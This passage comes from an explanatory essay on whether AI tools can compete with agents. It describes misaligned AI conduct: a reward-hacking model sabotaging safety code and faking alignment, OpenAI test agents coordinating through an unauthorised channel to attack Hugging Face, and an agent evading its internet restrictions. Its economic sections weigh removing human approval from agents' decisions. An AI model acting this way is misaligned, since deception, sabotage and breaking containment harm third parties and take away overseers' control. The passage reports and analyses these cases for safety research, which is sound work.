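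Researchers call this reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They started with a pretrained model and taught it ways to cheat, either through further training on artificial documents or through its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where cheating was possible.

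The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks, although the training had not directly rewarded that behaviour. When the researchers asked it to work on code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning included pretending to be well-behaved in about half of its responses. It also cooperated with fictional criminals.

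Ordinary safety training on chat conversations fixed the model's behaviour in chats, but the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Three other measures worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The researchers call the last measure inoculation prompting, and it required adding one line to the prompt. With this line, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

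That result is hard to explain by reward alone, because the model earned the same rewards for the same cheating with and without the extra line. Marks and colleagues' explanation of the insecure-code experiments fits better, because someone who cheats with permission need not be untrustworthy in other ways. Reward still mattered, because the broader misbehaviour appeared as the model learned to cheat.

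The study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of cheating and chose tasks that allowed it. But it is stronger evidence about cause than the surveys of finished models, since the researchers could compare a model before and after it learned to cheat.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another.

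METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning and published its findings in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They appeared to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers. Levine adds that another AI agent, not a human, gave hundreds of the agents the goal of attacking the site.

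The agents' interest in the scoring resembles the behavior that the programmer's checker rewards. A system that has learned to raise its score by any available means would have reason to find out how the score works. But the agents were in a hacking exercise, where their job was to look for weaknesses, and they were reading messages from others who proposed a target. A model that was only continuing the scene in character might have written the same next step. Much of the evidence about the agents' aims also comes from their written reasoning, which may leave out some of what caused their actions.

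About 500 of the agents didn't join in. It would help to know whether they had read the same messages as the agents that did. If they hadn't, the messages would look more important, but if they had, something else would have to explain the difference, such as chance or the state of each agent's own task.

### Telling a learned goal from an imitated one

Bengio and colleagues expect both causes to operate, but the two explanations predict different results when researchers change one thing at a time.

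| Comparison | If reward instilled the goal | If context evoked a character |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before and after training on completed tasks, with identical prompts and tools | The behaviour appears only afterwards | It appears before as well, if the model is able enough |
| The same trained model in a story-like setting and a plain one | The behaviour stays much the same | It weakens in the plain setting |
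| The same task, but with a score that the behaviour can't improve | The behaviour stops once the model learns this | It continues while it fits the scene |
| The same later training, after pretraining with fewer stories of rogue AI | Little changes | The behaviour becomes rarer |

The first comparison is the most informative, but developers would have to make it carefully, since a base model may fail to attack a computer only because it can't sustain a long task. To avoid this problem, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks until they are equally capable, using a checker that rewards cheating by the first copy and catches it in the second. They would then put both copies in the same scaffold and vary the context. If the first copy misbehaved in every context and the second in none, the reward would be the cause. The context would be the cause if both copies misbehaved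 whenever the prompt suggested a hacking contest.

The answer may well be a mixture, in which context evokes a character and reward makes it more common. To detect that, researchers could also vary how often the model shows the behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of experiment with a harmless behaviour. The researchers trained some versions of a model to produce a certain film quotation 20% of the time, to study how the starting frequency affects what reinforcement learning does. A similar experiment could test cheating. If the reward increased cheating only in models that already cheated often, that would point to imitation as the source. If models that had almost never cheated ended up cheating just as much, and kept doing so in unfamiliar settings, the reward would be the better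 explanation.

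## Whether tools can compete with agents

Companies choose to reward their models for results and connect them to tools, so they could choose not to. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that few will refrain for long. The essay's economic argument is that a system that acts is faster and cheaper than one that waits for a person. Its technical argument is that a system learns better when it chooses its own data, computation and experiments.

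### What waiting for a person costs

The economic argument for agents is that customers want results. People use a route planner to get somewhere, and a self-driving car takes them there. A tool leaves the remaining work to a person, who soon becomes the slowest part of the process.

Suppose a task requires 100 decisions, a model takes one minute to make each one, and each decision then waits ten minutes for a person's approval.

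| Who approves | Computing | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, every decision | 100 minutes | 1,000 minutes | 1,100 minutes |
| A person, every decision, with a model ten times as fast | 10 minutes | 1,000 minutes | 1,010 minutes |
| A person, only the five riskiest decisions | 100 minutes | 50 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Nobody | 100 minutes | None | 100 minutes |
| Nobody, with a model ten times as fast | 10 minutes | None | 10 minutes |

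The faster model cuts the total time by 8% if a person approves everything and by 90% if nobody does. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one step can't save more time than the step took. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading. If human review causes half the delay, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as models improve. Here, removing them makes the process 11 times as fast with the slower model and 101 times as fast with the faster one.

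A company could keep most of the speed by having a person approve only the five riskiest decisions. But if the model picks those five, the person won't see the risks that the model has overlooked.

The table doesn't account for the mistakes that review catches. Suppose a task takes 100 decisions, and each unreviewed decision has a 1% chance of ruining it. The agent then succeeds in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its attempts, and needs 273 minutes on average for each success. If a reviewer catches nine in ten mistakes, 90% of attempts succeed, but each success takes about 1,216 minutes. The agent is still more than four times as fast, provided that people can recognise a failed attempt and discard it without losing time or doing harm. This is often true of a draft program with good tests, but not of a bank transfer or an operation on a patient.

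Reviewers may also become less useful as machines improve. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players picked from moves their programs suggested. By about 2007, human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

YouTube benefited commercially from agency in a different way, by influencing its users. It replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. Gwern quotes the lead researcher, who called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years and explained that "we can really lead the users toward a different state". This influence also makes such a system worrying.

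*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also says that laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

### What an economy without agents would give up

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, tried to estimate the economic incentive to build agents. Its model compares a "Tool World", where AI only makes people more productive, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace workers and researchers and make copies of itself. In 1,000 simulations of 2025 to 2045, output grows by an average of 2.0% a year with tools and 5.8% with agents. By 2045 the economy with agents is about 3.6 times as large on average.

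A few simulations with explosive growth pull that average up. The median growth rate with agents is 4.6%, and 20 years at that rate would make the economy about 1.7 times as large as the one with tools. The result also depends on the set-up, because AI researchers can multiply in the world with agents, while a slowly growing human workforce limits the world with tools. And Sytsma assumes that somebody has already made the agents safe.

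Sytsma then calculates that the safety of tools would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's output to make up for the growth lost up to 2045, depending on how strongly the people choosing dislike risk. Sytsma calls this a relatively modest threshold, since preventing human extinction would be worth far more. But a company that builds agents keeps much of the profit and bears only a small part of the risk, so it may build them even if society as a whole would lose.

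### Learning by choosing

Gwern considers the technical argument more important. A system that picks its own data can learn much faster than an ordinary predictor, which learns from whatever data its developers supply. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest dose of a drug that kills a bacterium, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 milligrams. It could start at 500, move to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. This would narrow the answer down to a milligram in ten experiments, compared with about 2,000 if it tested doses at random. Gwern cites a similar general result for a simple problem, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

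The essay describes useful choices that AI systems can make at every level of machine learning. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to work on a hard question. Training programs can choose the next examples, the size of each adjustment and even the design of the network. At the outermost level, a system acts in the world and learns from what happens. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Programs that learn only from human games can respond badly to a strategy so poor that no human would try it, because their data contain no examples of it.

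Gwern also gives a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can do anything a tool can. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time to make up for what it loses by exploring. Those are large assumptions in fields like medicine, where a bad experiment can kill someone.

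Most of the choices on Gwern's list don't make a system an agent in the sense that matters for safety. Language models already give more weight to some parts of their input, and a base model that does so is still a predictor, as is a model whose training program adjusted its own settings. Only choices about what to do in the world steer events, and a person can approve many of those. Finding the dose takes ten approvals, or 100 minutes of waiting, which hardly matters if the bacteria need a day to grow. A robot that learns to grip by trying a million movements would spend 19 years waiting for approval. The technical argument is therefore strongest for tasks that take a great many small actions to learn, which are also the tasks where waiting for approval takes longest.

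Language models weaken the argument further. Gwern wrote that a tool gives its best guess from a fixed dataset, and that collecting more data probably won't help much because it will resemble what the tool already has. But more text of the same kind improved language models greatly. They acquired most of their broad knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of documents, before any reinforcement learning.

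### One agent or many services

Drexler's services can act without waiting for approval at every step, but critics still doubt that they could match a single agent, because dividing up a task loses something. Ngo argues in *Comments on CAIS* (comprehensive AI services) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

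His example is writing that critique. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and reading, and he revised it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Even if engineers could divide the work, he expected them to do it badly, because people don't understand the best ways to represent a problem. Systems that learn their own internal divisions already beat hand-designed ones on fairly simple tasks. People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do, so if many services needed similar abilities, building one system with all of them would be more efficient.

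In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argued that unified agents offer "no compelling value" because no single job requires every ability, and an agent that had them all would still need some mechanism to coordinate them. He thinks the same mechanism could coordinate separate services. For instance, services could exchange learned numerical codes instead of sentences, and developers could train frequently used combinations together. He also expects few useful connections between fields as different as organic chemistry and ancient Greek.

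The approach in this reply preserves the services' performance but makes them somewhat less safe, because people can check a list of molecules that one service passes to another but can't read a learned code. The more tightly developers join the services to keep up with a unified agent, the less safety they gain from keeping them separate.

Large language models have since shown that one network can translate, write programs and explain chemistry. After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler accepted that this significantly weakens his claim that unified systems are harder to build, though he didn't think it decisive. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he cites contrary evidence, including a 2024 observation by Berkeley researchers that the best results increasingly come from systems with several components. Both trends are real, because developers have unified the model but often surround it with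 other programs.

Ngo also expects pressure to remove people from the decisions that Drexler reserves for them. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, a company has no reason to employ one. The company might then combine its AI services into one system and instruct that system to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

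### What agents achieved in 2025 and 2026

METR found in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the length of software tasks that agents complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* links the acceleration to the release of the first "reasoning model", which it describes as roughly the first model trained as an agent. The timing fits Gwern's technical argument. But developers also improved pretraining over the same period, and METR didn't compare the agents with people using equally advanced tools.

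Companies are adopting agents faster than they are profiting from them. McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. According to MIT Sloan's *AI Boosts Worker Productivity* (September 2026), a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

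Amdahl's law may explain part of that gap. If people still decide what to build, review the code and find customers, faster coding can save at most the time that coding used to take. The small gain so far is a reason to doubt the largest forecasts, and also a reason for companies to automate the remaining steps.

AI laboratories report larger changes in their own work. *When AI Builds Itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the September figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes a less favourable outside test, in which agents were given the research questions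 of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

Predictors still lead in fields where people need only the prediction itself, such as weather forecasting (AIFS) and estimating the effects of mutations (AlphaGenome). An agent might use models like these, but acting in the world wouldn't help it forecast Tuesday's rain from Monday's measurements. These fields also have plentiful records of the right answers, and such records are much harder to collect for a task such as running a company.

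Agents' misconduct has also delayed their developers' work. *OpenAI to Rewrite Its Safety Rules Post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. The Press Trust of India reported that in September, after another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would stop all other training and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

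A model that could only display text would have avoided most of these delays, so a comparison of agents with tools should count the delays as well as the running costs. But the incidents did not persuade the developers of agents to go back to tools. OpenAI presented its pause on tool use as temporary, to last until it was confident in new safeguards.

### Putting the agency into explicit code

Bengio doesn't expect the demand for agents to go away. In his interview with Wiblin, he said his earlier presentations had overemphasized the non-agentic predictor. He answers the argument that tools can't compete with agents by pointing to the scaffold he and his colleagues propose, which keeps the agency in code that people can inspect.

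The basic step, according to the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, is to use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. In the parcel example, the false flood warning scored 0.97 and the bridge 0.9 because the score covered only the chance of the parcel arriving by noon. If the score were instead the probability that the parcel arrives and nobody is harmed, the warning might score 0.05 and the bridge 0.89.

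This could remove most of the delay that makes tools uncompetitive. If the predictor took six seconds to check each of the 100 decisions, the checks would add ten minutes to the task instead of 1,000. Whether the design could compete would then depend on the quality of its predictions rather than the speed of human approval.

The search for high-scoring actions can still find the predictor's errors, just as an agent can by submitting thousands of harmful suggestions. Bengio compares this to jailbreaking, where someone finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. He proposes that the predictor also estimate how reliable each answer is, so that the code can reject actions when the estimate is low. This doesn't help when the predictor rates a wrong answer as reliable.

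Cost is a more immediate obstacle. According to Wiblin's summary, LawZero has raised about $35 million and would need billions to train a model that could compete with the most advanced ones. Bengio answered that developers could reuse most of their existing methods, and that the result might even be more capable. Wiblin doubted this, because companies would presumably invest more in the design if it were true. Bengio replied that companies don't yet understand the design, and that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to what they already have. Wiblin suggested that a company falling behind might have more reason to try something different, but neither of them named one.

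Even a successful design could arrive after companies have come to rely on agents. It would probably be used first to check those agents, which doesn't require replacing them.

### Rules that would hold developers to tools

If competition makes restraint too expensive for any one company, a rule for all companies might work better. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, has argued for such restraint. According to Sytsma, Tegmark holds that controllable tools could bring great advances in health care, climate and development without the existential risks of AGI.

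In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, proposed preventing developers from building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, while letting them build systems that lack at least one of the three. AlphaFold would be allowed because it is neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car because it is narrow. Aguirre would enforce this rule by limiting the computing power that developers may use to train and run models, and by imposing strict legal liability for systems that combine all three properties.

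Autonomy is hard to define in a rule because it depends on how people use a model. The same weights can answer a question in one program and book a train in another. A company could also satisfy a requirement for human approval by having an employee press a button 100 times without reviewing each action. Gwern shows that even Google Maps, the standard example of a tool, is hard to classify. It only displays routes, but Google probably tests different versions on its users and keeps those that increase use. Drivers who follow the routes change the traffic, and the new traffic data go back into the system. Gwern suggests that this makes Google Maps a "secret agent" with a hidden goal, although nobody designed it as one.

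Computing power is easier to measure than autonomy, since the largest training runs need very large data centres. But a limit on computing power would restrict a very large predictor and not a small agent. It also wouldn't stop someone from turning a model whose weights are already public into an agent by adding a scaffold. Liability could apply in those cases, but only after the harm, and only if a court could identify who was responsible and that person could pay.

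The Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that researchers will build agents even if developing them is banned. Promoting tools in the meantime could make those agents more dangerous, it warns, because they could immediately use all the planning ability that had built up in the tools. It therefore raises the possibility of speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on language models that plan. This argument is weaker now that companies turn each new model into an agent almost as soon as they have trained it, which leaves little unused ability to build up. The problem would return if a ban on agents held for ten years and then failed.
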